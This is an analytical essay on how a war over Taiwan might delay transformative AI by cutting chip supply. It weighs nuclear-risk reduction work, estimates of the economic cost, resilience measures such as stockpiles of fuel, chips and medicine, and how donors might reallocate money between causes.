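Nobody knows the yearly risk that nuclear weapons will be used. Historians have collected dozens of incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they disagree about how close each one came. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 doesn't settle the matter either, because it may have been luck. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use would be about 67 per cent, and with a risk of 2 per cent it would still be 19 per cent.

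| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 7 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 14.0% |

The middle column is the relevant one for a conflict over Taiwan, which would probably delay transformative AI by about two years, not ten. If AI was five years away, a two-year delay adds about one percentage point at a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that a war between China and the United States had a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear. It would pack about ten years' worth of ordinary risk into a few weeks or months, and so add five times as much danger as the delay. Both figures are illustrative, but the war would have to be remarkably safe for the delay to matter more. (The yearly 0.5 per cent already includes some risk from Taiwan, so anyone adding the two together should first take that part out.)

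The risk might not stay constant after the war. Two hostile powers rebuilding their forces could face a yearly risk of 1 per cent or more, in which case the two extra years would add about two percentage points. A frightening war could instead push them into serious arms control, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the United States and the Soviet Union.

A longer period of risk makes work to reduce that risk more cost-effective only if the work's effects last. For example, a hotline that permanently cut the yearly risk of nuclear war by a hundredth, from 0.5 to 0.495 per cent, would lower the chance of war by about 0.025 percentage points over 5 years and 0.07 over 15, making it almost three times as valuable over the longer period. A programme that achieved the same cut only while it was funded would also cost three times as much over 15 years, so each dollar would do about as much good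 as it would over 5.

The exposure argument also assumes that transformative AI would end or greatly reduce the danger, but it might increase it. AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers would make a first strike more tempting, and a government that feared falling permanently behind might take risks it would now avoid. If so, a delay would postpone the most dangerous years.

### What the work consists of, and whether it helps

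Some work on nuclear risk is prevention, some is damage limitation, and some is both.

| Work | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Prevention | Fewer dangerous encounters after a Cold War agreement |
| Crisis hotlines | Both | Use in real crises, but also calls that nobody answered |
| Limits on targets | Damage limitation | Some mutual restraint in wargames |
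| Ceasefire terms prepared in advance | Damage limitation | Several successes in wargames |
| Plans for after first nuclear use | Damage limitation | A handful of wargames |
| Arms control | Both | Large cuts since the Cold War, none involving China |

The best case for hotlines comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, they used it to explain the movements of their forces, which may have prevented a misunderstanding, though nobody knows whether they would have gone to war without it.

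China's record with such lines is worse. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A Chinese leader may think that an open line encourages the Americans to take more risks, so the obstacle is political, and better equipment won't remove it.

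Relations between the US and Chinese armed forces have since improved. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officials also met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. In September the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026). Neither the Newsroom America report nor Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions a signing.

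The United States could order its commanders not to attack China's missile submarines, early-warning radars and the command centres that control nuclear forces, while still allowing attacks on ports and airfields. Mark Cancian recommends against a ban on all mainland strikes because, judging by the war games, it would give up a military advantage for little extra safety. But when the rules kept American forces from striking the mainland, teams playing China sometimes left Guam and Japan alone in return. A narrow list of protected targets seems a sensible compromise, since the United States would give up much less military advantage than under a complete ban.

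Preparing an acceptable way out is probably the most promising work, because the fear of a humiliating defeat caused most of the nuclear use in the games. Five games ended with a phased Chinese withdrawal. Taiwan stayed free, and Beijing got its soldiers back and could tell its public that it had only meant to punish the island. American officials and their allies could work out such terms in advance. But a leaked draft might persuade Beijing that an invasion would carry little risk, or persuade the Taiwanese that Washington was planning to betray them.

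*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists four broad choices for a side that has suffered a first nuclear attack: escalating, de-escalating, terminating and persisting. In the games, American teams that persisted with conventional weapons only drew more nuclear attacks. All three teams that hit cities, or targets inside them, brought about a general nuclear war. One team used eight warheads against Chinese troops on Taiwan and got a ceasefire. Cancian recommends preparing for that option, but a single success is very weak evidence for a plan to fight a nuclear war. The finding about cities is better supported, and planners could act on it by removing targets near large populations from any limited nuclear option.

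Philanthropy pays for only a little of this work. The MacArthur Foundation, long the field's largest private funder, decided in 2021 to leave it. Estimates from the early 2020s put all private funding at roughly $30 million to $50 million a year, though the total may have changed since. By comparison, the American government expects to spend more than $540 billion just on acquiring new nuclear weapons and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them, according to Matthew Cancian. Private donors can pay for analysts, unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, and wargames, though they can't reopen official talks or answer a hotline. Even the CSIS and MIT games relied on a grant from the US Department of Defense, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, though family foundations supported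 MIT's part.

Because the field of nuclear risk reduction is small, extra money could make a difference, but no study could show that it had. If a grant cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.495 per cent, the outcome would almost always be the same as without the grant. Donors therefore have to judge such work by whether officials adopt its proposals and whether the reasoning behind them is sound.

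### Work that has to come before the war

Most of this work must start before a war to be useful. Governments at war have little time to negotiate rules on targeting, and training an expert on Chinese nuclear policy takes years. This might seem to exclude nuclear work from the causes that gain in a delayed world, because the chance to help will have passed by then.

The point about timing is correct, so donors would have to pay for the work now, without knowing whether a war will come. They should multiply the work's benefits by the probability of a war, but not by the probability that the war also delays AI.

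A war over Taiwan that stopped short of nuclear use might create an opening for arms control, as the Cuban missile crisis did. That crisis led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning most nuclear tests, partly because officials had been discussing both beforehand. Arms control negotiated after a Taiwan war would have the extra years before transformative AI in which to reduce risk, but it would also need people who already knew the subject and had proposals ready.

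Preparation could matter once fighting has begun. In the war games, the organisers gave every team a way to send messages to the enemy and a list of possible ceasefire terms, and five of the 15 wars ended with China withdrawing. Real commanders would have no such channel or list unless someone had arranged them beforehand.

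## The economic loss and the case for resilience

Even if nobody used nuclear weapons, a year-long blockade of Taiwan could cost the world about 5 per cent of its output, and a war between China and the United States about 10 per cent. Governments and companies will pay for most of what could reduce those losses, such as fuel tanks and new fabs. Philanthropy could do more for poor countries, which would lose income, credit and aid because of a conflict they had no part in.

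### What the main estimates count

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company, produced the best-known figures. Its first version put the cost at $5 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war, as MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports. It updated them in February 2026, in a report that Insurance Journal reprinted. A war would now cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output. A blockade would cost 5.3 per cent, which works out at about $5.9 trillion. Bloomberg models three kinds of damage:

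- **Chips.** Losing Taiwan removes 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that the industries using them shrink in line with the supply, then adds the losses of their own suppliers, such as steelmakers.
- **Trade.** In a war, the United States and China stop trading with each other, American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. In a blockade the tariffs are milder and the ports stay open.
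- **Finance.** Markets panic about as badly as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, or less than half as badly in a blockade.

The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a Sydney think tank, estimated a much lower loss from a blockade, $2.7 trillion or 2.8 per cent of world output in the first year. Its method, set out in Vision of Humanity (2023), considers only trade. It assumes that every country loses 40 per cent of its trade with Taiwan and 15 to 20 per cent of its trade with China, and that each loss of trade equal to 1 per cent of a country's output reduces its output by 1.25 per cent. Taiwan's trade equals 79 per cent of its output, so its output falls by 0.79 × 0.40 × 1.25, or about 40 per cent.

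Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. Rhodium added up $1.6 trillion in yearly sales by companies that need Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its bank credit. It says the total isn't an estimate of lost output.

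| Estimate | Event | What it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2026 | War lasting a year | Bans on rare-earth exports, a crash in AI investment | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% of world output |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | Blockade lasting a year | A crash in AI investment | About $5.9 trillion, 5.3% |
| IEP, 2023 | First year of a blockade | The special role of chips, lost investment | $2.7 trillion, 2.8% |
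| Rhodium | Blockade, at yearly rates | Sanctions, fighting, knock-on losses | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk |

Bloomberg's and IEP's estimates differ mostly because they treat chips differently. If a missing $2 chip holds up a $30,000 car, IEP counts $2 of lost trade, while Bloomberg counts the lost car, which is closer to the truth. Rhodium also allows for the lost car, but it counts the carmaker's sales, which include parts bought from other firms, and leaves out the later effects on those suppliers. These two choices push Rhodium's total in opposite directions, so its closeness to IEP's figure is a coincidence.

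Sanctions are another reason for the spread in estimates. The Atlantic Council (2023), working with Rhodium, found that severe sanctions by the G7 group of rich democracies could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows. Adding this to Bloomberg's total would involve double counting, because that total already includes a version of sanctions in the form of tariffs. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports a CSIS finding that nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, but this should not all be counted as lost, since in a limited conflict many ships could sail round the other side of Taiwan.

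Bloomberg's estimate that Taiwan would lose 12.5 per cent of its output in a year-long total blockade looks too low. The CSIS games suggest that nearly all manufacturing would stop in the ninth week if no fuel arrived, so IEP's estimate of 40 per cent is more believable. The error hardly affects the world total, because Taiwan accounts for less than 1 per cent of world output.

### Why the AI boom barely shows in the 2026 figures

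Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a war rose by only 6 per cent in dollars between the two versions and fell slightly as a share of world output. China's expected loss fell from 16.7 per cent, the 2024 figure in USIP's *Costly Conflict*, to 11 per cent. One likely reason is that the update assumes China keeps its own older chips at home, which protects its factories but harms other countries.

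The update uses trade data from 2022, before most of the AI boom. If companies stopped most of the nearly $1 trillion a year they now spend on AI chips and data centres, the loss could grow by up to a percentage point of world output, though the electronics figures already include some of that amount.

A stock market crash would reduce spending by much less than it reduced shareholders' wealth. Bloomberg values TSMC's ten largest customers at $14 trillion. If their shares fell by 40 per cent, shareholders would lose $5.6 trillion, but people typically cut their spending by only a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, spending would fall by about $170 billion. The greater danger is that companies would cancel investments, because that reduces output directly.

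In a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that American output would fall by 11 per cent and Chinese output by 16 per cent if Taiwan's chips stopped, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Bloomberg's estimates for the United States are lower, at 3.2 per cent in a blockade and 6.6 per cent in a war. The association's members were seeking subsidies for American fabs at the time, so they had an interest in a high estimate, though this doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

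Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, makes the boldest comparison. He says in Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. That might be true in dollars, because the world economy is many times larger than it was in 1945. It is very unlikely as a share of output, since none of these estimates comes close to the destruction of the 1940s. IEP now also quotes $10 trillion for a war, in a later article on Vision of Humanity, but it gives no method and may be repeating Bloomberg. The $10 trillion figure therefore has less independent support than its popularity suggests.

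### What the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 showed

In spring 2020 carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a long slump. Chipmakers sold the capacity to companies making laptops and other electronics. When people started buying cars again, carmakers had to join the back of the queue, and many waited more than six months. European car production fell by about 13 per cent in 2021, according to Rhodium Group, with a drop of nearly 20 per cent in Germany and over 25 per cent in Italy.

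The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers worldwide would lose 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales that year. A car then contained roughly $500 worth of chips, so all the chips in those vehicles would have cost less than $4 billion. The estimated loss in sales was more than 50 times that amount, and often only one or two chips per car were missing.

Akimitsu's general explanation for this pattern is that a chip makes up so little of a product's cost that doubling its price hardly matters, but the product can't be made without it. Akimitsu also cites research which found that a supplier hit by a natural disaster harms its customers most when its product is specialised and hard to replace.

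The 2021 chip shortage supports Bloomberg's view that lost chips can stop whole industries. It is weaker evidence that output falls exactly in line with chip supply, because companies adapted. General Motors sold some cars without heated seats, Tesla rewrote software to use different chips, and many carmakers saved their chips for the most profitable models. World chip sales rose by about a quarter that year, so the problem was a shortage of particular chips at a time of high demand. A blockade of Taiwan would reduce the total supply, leaving companies with fewer substitutes.

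Stocks of chips would matter most in a short conflict. Bloomberg expects companies to run out within weeks, but according to the McKinsey report, many of the biggest American technology companies could last several months. As a rough example, the five-month blockade loses up to 28 weeks of chip production. Companies with eight weeks of stock would then go without Taiwanese chips for the equivalent of 20 weeks. At Bloomberg's rate of $5.9 trillion a year, that would cost the world about $2.3 trillion. This is probably a better guide to the likely cost than the full-year figure, because Bloomberg expects a blockade to end well within a year.

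### The harm to countries outside the conflict

Rich countries that trade heavily with East Asia would lose the most output. In Bloomberg's war scenario, South Korea loses 23 per cent of its output, Japan 14.7 per cent, the European Union 10.9 per cent and India 8 per cent. Most of these countries can borrow to protect their people, but many poorer ones can't.

Beardsley, Park and Wei (2024), in *Second Order Impacts of Aggression Toward Taiwan*, modelled six scenarios, from a blockade with little response to a regional war. They project that output would fall by:

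- 1 to 6 per cent in eleven African countries, including Angola, Malawi, South Africa and Zambia
- 1 to 2.5 per cent in ten West African countries, including Ghana and Senegal
- 1 to 3.5 per cent in much of Asia, including Cambodia, India and Vietnam
- 4.5 to 9 per cent in Albania, Belarus, Moldova and North Macedonia

IEP expects larger losses in South-East Asia. Vision of Humanity's *Assessing the global economic ramifications of a Chinese blockade on Taiwan* estimates them at 3 to 6 per cent in countries such as Laos and Vietnam. The two models' estimates differ in size, but both project losses in countries that buy very few advanced chips.

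Trade with China is the main reason. If Chinese factories slow down, they buy less copper, cobalt and oil, and the countries that sell these lose export income and tax revenue. Beardsley and colleagues single out the Democratic Republic of Congo, Chile, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe as likely to suffer economic turmoil. They also expect the poorest African countries to feel the worst effects in the medium to long run, so donors who planned only for the first few months might stop helping too soon.

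Rhodium thinks China would probably also pause new lending and investment abroad, which total around $100 billion a year. Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos have relied on China to renew old loans, so they could face a debt crisis even if their exports did not fall.

The effects on food and fuel would differ from those of the Hormuz closure, which cut supplies of oil, gas and fertiliser directly. Neither Taiwan nor China is a large exporter of grain or crude oil. Oil might become cheaper because China would import less of it, which would help importers such as Kenya and hurt exporters such as Angola. Fertiliser is the bigger worry, because China is one of the world's largest exporters and has restricted exports before to protect its own farmers. If fertiliser doubled in price just before planting, it would affect even a farmer in Malawi who had not noticed the shortage of chips. Weaker currencies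 would also make imported food more expensive for people who already spend half their income on food.

Aid would probably fall when it was most needed. Some governments set their aid as a share of national income. If European incomes fell by 10.9 per cent, a $10 billion aid budget set this way would shrink by about $1.1 billion without anyone deciding to cut it. Deliberate cuts could be much larger. In 2025 Britain announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence, and a war in Asia would put many governments under similar pressure.

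### Fuel and electricity in Taiwan

Economic resilience is the ability to keep essential services going and recover quickly. A Taiwanese hospital that still had electricity and insulin in the fourth month of a blockade would be resilient, even if nobody could buy a new phone.

Gas is the obvious place to start because it runs out first. The war games assume that five tankers carry a week's supply, so storing another ten days' supply would take about seven more tanks, each holding one tanker's load. If a tank costs $200 million and the gas in it $45 million, the total is about $1.7 billion. That is roughly a quarter of the extra spending that CPC, the state gas importer, expected because of the Hormuz closure.

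Stockpiling coal would be a cheaper way to maintain the electricity supply. Taiwan's power stations burn around 3.3 million tonnes a month, which would cost about $400 million at $120 a tonne, and storing it takes little more than a guarded yard. An extra month's supply could delay the halt in chip production from about the ninth week to the thirteenth. The obstacle is political, because people who live near coal plants want them closed. These costs are rough, but Taiwan's government could clearly afford them, and a foundation would add little by buying fuel for a rich country.

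#### The nuclear referendum

In a referendum on 28 November 2026, Taiwan's voters backed a return to nuclear power to revitalise the economy and so end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. About 62 per cent voted yes, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) gives the count as 7,434,677 to 4,557,768. The yes votes easily passed the legal threshold of about 5 million.

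A referendum in August 2025 had failed to reach that threshold, although most of those who voted wanted the last nuclear plant to restart. Turnout rose from 29.53 per cent then to 62.79 per cent this time because a change in the law allowed the vote to be held on the same day as local elections. In *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (ABC News, 2026), one political scientist said that the issue had barely come up in the campaign and that the opposition Kuomintang had used it to bring out its supporters. The result may therefore overstate public enthusiasm.

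The vote doesn't restart any reactor. The cabinet says it will respect the result but insists on three conditions: assured safety, a solution for the waste, and social consensus. ABC News reports that Maanshan, the plant that closed in 2025, is being refurbished and could be running again in two years.

Restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant would help in a blockade because a reactor can run for about 18 months on the fuel inside it. But Maanshan supplied only about 6 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. Once the coal ran out in a total blockade, Taiwan would have about 24 per cent of its normal supply with the plant, compared with about 18 per cent without it. The extra power would be very valuable to hospitals and water pumps, but chip production would stop either way. Reactors also need a working grid, so the plant would be of little use if China bombed the power lines.

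### Chip stocks, second suppliers and new fabs

In 2023 the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, proposed two ways to build up stocks of chips. The Department of Defense would buy the chips for important weapons years in advance, sometimes buying enough to last a weapon's whole life. Companies that use chips, such as carmakers, would get a 25 per cent tax credit on stocks beyond 45 days of use.

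Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) objects that chips are hard to stockpile or swap. Companies that change suppliers have to alter their software and get their products certified again. This is a good argument against a general reserve of chips but a weaker one against each company storing the exact parts it uses. AI accelerators would be a poor choice for storage because newer models soon outclass them, whereas the controller in a water pump may stay the same for 15 years. Hospitals and utilities would often do better to store finished circuit boards, because a loose chip is useless without a factory to mount it. If everyone started hoarding after a crisis had begun, they would make the shortage worse, as they did in 2021.

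A second supplier protects a company for longer than a stockpile, but it costs more. Mickle reports that American-made chips are over 25 per cent more expensive, and that Apple, Nvidia and others placed few new orders for them even after a secret CIA briefing in 2023. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey described executives' thinking as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". A company that pays for protection has higher costs than its competitors every year, but if it goes without and fails when supply is cut off, its competitors will fail too. Governments therefore have a reason to subsidise or require second suppliers.

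Most of the money goes to new fabs. Vision of Humanity reports more than $450 billion of private investment in the United States since the CHIPS Act of 2022, over $103 billion committed in Europe, and more than $470 billion planned in South Korea by 2047. The industry group SEMI, which Mickle cites, expects about $200 billion of American spending by 2030 to raise the country's capacity by half. The United States would still have only about 10 per cent of world production, because other countries are building too. A fab that TSMC is building in Dresden with three European companies will cost €10 billion, so a $10 million grant would pay for about a thousandth of it.

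### Food and medicine

Taiwan is better prepared for a shortage of food than for a shortage of fuel. In 2024 the Taipei Times put Taiwan's food storage at about ten months' supply. Taiwan would have difficulty refrigerating, milling and distributing the food without enough electricity or diesel.

Medicine could become urgent much sooner. More than 90,000 people in Taiwan depend on dialysis, one of the highest rates in the world. Most need treatment three times a week, which requires electricity, clean water and disposable filters. Many would die within two weeks if it stopped. Filters and insulin are light enough to airlift, provided someone had worked out the quantities and found suppliers in advance. Taiwan's government can pay for stockpiles of these supplies, and a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for an independent study of which supplies would run out first.

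Poor countries would also need a plan for medicine. India makes cheap generic drugs for much of Africa and buys most of its imported active ingredients from China. If a war cut that trade, clinics in Mozambique could run short of antibiotics months later. Health ministries and UN agencies could identify the drugs that depend on a single Chinese supplier, then hold larger stocks of them or approve a second supplier. The same approach would work for fertiliser.

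| Measure | Who can pay | Rough cost | What philanthropy could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more days of gas in Taiwan | CPC, through taxes or energy bills | $1.7 billion | Almost nothing |
| A month's more coal in Taiwan | The state power company | $400 million | Almost nothing |
| Stocks of chips | Companies, with a tax credit | $250 million in credits per $1 billion of chips | A public list of parts that hospitals and utilities can't replace |
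| Second suppliers | Companies, with subsidies | Over 25% more for American-made chips | Research on which rules would work |
| Fabs abroad | Governments and chipmakers | €10 billion for one in Dresden | Nothing |
| Medicine plans for Taiwan | Taiwan's government | Under $1 million for a study, more for stocks | Independent studies and exercises |
| Food and medicine plans for poor countries | Aid agencies and development banks | A few million dollars for plans, far more for stocks | Much of the planning and some first stocks |

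### Would philanthropy make any difference?

The main objection to funding resilience is that governments and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. They also have stronger reasons to spend than any donor, because their own economies and profits are at stake. A foundation that gave $10 million to chip manufacturing would add about 0.002 per cent to the American total.

But almost all of this money goes to fabs, which would do nothing for a clinic in Mozambique. Taiwan's allies have little reason to plan for countries outside the conflict, and those countries have more immediate problems. A small grant here could pay for work that nobody else would do. However, there seems to be no public tally of what donors already spend on this work, so it is hard to check how neglected it is.

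Suppose a $5 million plan would save poor countries $500 million in a conflict if officials followed it, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a conflict in the ten years before the plan goes out of date. If officials were certain to follow the plan, it would save $200 million on average, or 40 times its cost. If the chance were only one in ten, it would save four times its cost on average, and other ways of helping the same people might do as well. Donors should therefore prefer plans that a health ministry or UN agency has asked for and has the staff to carry out.

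The best of these plans would also be useful in other emergencies. A second source of antibiotics helps in a pandemic, and a fertiliser reserve would have helped during the Hormuz closure. That makes the plans safer investments, but it also means much of the case for them has nothing to do with Taiwan. The case doesn't depend on a delay to AI either, because a family that can't afford food during the first year of a blockade needs help whenever transformative AI arrives.

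## How far the scenario should change the division of resources between causes

A war over Taiwan that delays AI is unlikely enough that most donors should move only a few per cent of their money because of it. This limit doesn't apply to funding for work to prevent the conflict, because a war would be a disaster whether or not it delayed AI.

A simple rule shows how far resources should lean towards the causes that gain in a delayed world, as the argument's fifth premise recommends. The value of a further dollar to a cause is the sum, over possible worlds *w*, of each world's probability times the dollar's value there:

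V = Σ P(*w*) × v(*w*)

The research group Forethought uses the same rule in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) to compare early and late dates for advanced AI, and calls the second factor "leverage".

### From four probabilities to 14 per cent

Suppose that over roughly the next five years:

- the chance of a conflict over Taiwan is 20 per cent
- the chance that it halts most leading-edge chip production is 60 per cent
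- the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is 50 per cent
- the chance that the halt delays AI by years is 60 per cent

The probability of a delayed world is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6 per cent. If a dollar spent on the cause does five times as much good there as in other worlds, its expected value is 0.964 × 1 + 0.036 × 5 = 1.144, about 14 per cent more than its value in those other worlds.

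The chance of a delay was higher in the section on AI progress, at 11 per cent, because it included conflicts at any date before transformative AI. With that figure, the gain would be 44 per cent, but much of it would come from conflicts in the 2030s, which today's donors still have time to plan for.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Number | Range tried | Gain to the cause |
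|---|---|---|
| Chance of a conflict (20%) | 10–40% | 7–29% |
| Chance that production halts (60%) | 30–90% | 7–22% |
| Chance that AI has not arrived (50%) | 10–90% | 3–26% |
| Chance of a delay of years (60%) | 30–90% | 7–22% |
| Value of a dollar in the delayed world (5 times) | 1.5–20 times | 2–68% |

Halving any of the four probabilities halves the gain, so the most important probability is the one informed people disagree about most, which is the chance that AI has not arrived. Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts might put it at 10 per cent, while someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might put it at 90 per cent. The value of a dollar in the delayed world matters even more and has the least evidence behind it.

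A 14 per cent increase in the value of giving to one cause would move little money. Suppose a donor splits $100 million evenly between two causes, and the value of another dollar in each is inversely proportional to the amount the donor has already spent there. If that value rises by 14 per cent for one cause, the best split becomes about $53 million to $47 million. If it were inversely proportional to only the square root of spending, the best split would be about $57 million to $43 million.

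### Why few projects would be worth five times as much

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners should take a wide range of dates for transformative AI seriously. His median estimate is 2038, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within about three years and a 20 per cent chance within five. A project that takes five years to pay off, such as writing a book, therefore has an 80 per cent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

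If a conflict began today and delayed by two years any AI that was due between three and five years from now, the project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. That would make the project worth an eighth more, far less than five times as much. The chance of a conflict that halts production is 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.6), so this possibility raises the project's value today by at most 1.5 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a conflict that began in the fourth year would come too late to help much.

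The same delay is more valuable to someone with short timelines. If the chance of transformative AI is 60 per cent within three years and 80 per cent within five, the delay doubles the project's chance of success, from 20 to 40 per cent. The gain today is then at most 12 per cent. But a person with these timelines must also expect AI to arrive before most conflicts could start. That makes the delay less likely, so short timelines still don't justify a large shift.

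Comparing the delayed world with an average world can lead a planner to overestimate the multiplier. Long projects do well in the delayed world partly because AI would have arrived late there even without the conflict. A planner who uses a broad range of AI arrival dates has already counted that advantage and should add only the effect of the conflict itself.

A factor of five is believable when the war directly raises the value of the work. For example, if the American and Chinese governments had stopped talking, a group of scientists from both countries who still trusted one another might be far more valuable than it is now.

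### Prevention changes the odds

The value of a hotline that might prevent a conflict is the reduction in the probability of the conflict, multiplied by how much worse the world is with the conflict than without it. The rule gives the wrong answer here because it holds the probabilities fixed, while prevention changes them. The hotline has no preventive value in the delayed world, where the conflict has already happened, so someone who applied the rule would wrongly conclude that the risk of such a world makes the hotline 3.6 per cent less valuable.

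If a $20 million programme lowered the chance of a conflict from 20 to 19.9 per cent, and that conflict would have been a five-month blockade costing the world $2.3 trillion, the programme would save $2.3 billion on average, before counting any deaths. If its true effect were a thousandth as large, it would save $2.3 million, less than it cost. As with nuclear work, no evaluation could show which effect the programme had.

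This calculation uses the full 20 per cent chance of a conflict, including conflicts that never threaten a fab. A delay to AI is one possible consequence, and in the worked case only 18 per cent of conflicts cause it (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6). The delay could count for or against prevention, depending on whether it does harm or good.

In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion of Taiwan adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points, the product of a 37 per cent chance of invasion within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that the United States then intervenes, and a 5 per cent chance that the resulting war turns nuclear. The other 0.6 points come from lost cooperation on AI and pandemics. McGuire and Ottinger put the combined risk from those two at 10 per cent, assume that American–Chinese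 cooperation could remove about a fifth of it, and expect an invasion to cut the prospects for cooperation by a third.

The two figures can't be added as they stand, because the nuclear figure accounts for the 37 per cent chance of invasion, while the cooperation figure assumes that an invasion happens. The corrected total is about 1.2 points. It would be about 3.1 points if an invasion were certain, so each percentage point cut from the chance of invasion would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 points.

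Even the corrected figure may be too high. McGuire and Ottinger expect any nuclear war between the two countries to use a large share of their weapons, but only three of the eight nuclear wargames at CSIS and MIT ended in general nuclear war. McGuire and Ottinger's calculation also leaves out the chip supply, so we can't use it to tell whether a delay to AI would make an invasion better or worse for the world.

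### Great-power war as a cause

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, have discussed great-power conflict as a cause for years. Tse (2018) presented it as a possible priority in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, at an effective altruism conference. Stephen Clare has since written two of the most detailed assessments, one for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and one for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

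Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War in the next hundred years at about one in three. It finds that most of the long-term danger from rivalry comes from failed cooperation and new technologies, and much less from the fighting itself. Two countries could cause a disaster without firing a missile if each rushed out a dangerous technology because it feared the other. The report therefore recommends funding Track II diplomacy, in which scientists, businesspeople and other unofficial representatives meet when their governments find it hard to.

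80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers by 2050 at about one in three, and calls a war between China and the United States the most worrying possibility. Clare's best guess is that war has a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance of seriously damaging humanity's long-term future this century.

Clare is much less confident that an extra person or dollar would help. By a rough count, 13,000 people already work on the most important parts of the problem, compared with an older estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI, which is almost certainly far too low today. Reducing tension between great powers could lower five risks: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons. But Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. A tenth of the progress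 on each of five risks would give at most half the benefit of working on one, so Clare advises most people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective on great-power war.

Taiwan is a narrower target than great-power war in general, which McGuire and Ottinger think answers part of Clare's objection. They suggest cheap weapons such as mines and drones for Taiwan, and credible American and Taiwanese promises not to seek formal independence. They reasonably argue that some good ideas remain untried, but their case is weaker because experts disagree about which ideas are good.

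Analysts disagree about which policies would make war less likely. The American think tank Brookings (2026) reports signs that some policymakers in Washington doubt that the United States could defeat an invasion, or perhaps even deter one at a reasonable cost. Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends supporting Taiwan without committing to fight for it, and says this would make Beijing more confident of a peaceful settlement. Others would expect the same policy to invite an attack. Sending Taiwan more weapons might deter China, or might lead it to attack before they arrive. A donor who funds advocacy on either side could therefore be making war more likely and would have no way of knowing.

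Unofficial dialogue carries less of this risk, because it doesn't depend on knowing which policy is right. Founders Pledge has backed a twice-yearly forum to coordinate unofficial and semi-official talks among Americans, Russians and Chinese. Its later study with a Canadian think tank, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, found little philanthropy aimed at extreme risks from technological rivalry. It still names tractability as its biggest concern, since such talks can't remove the strong reasons states have to compete.

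Great-power war could also get too much attention. Brookings (2025) argues that Washington's focus on it is obscuring other threats, most notably AI. For donors who already pay for AI safety, adding a few million dollars for dialogue seems reasonable, but moving half their budget would require far more confidence in the results than anyone has.

### Would the delay make AI safer?

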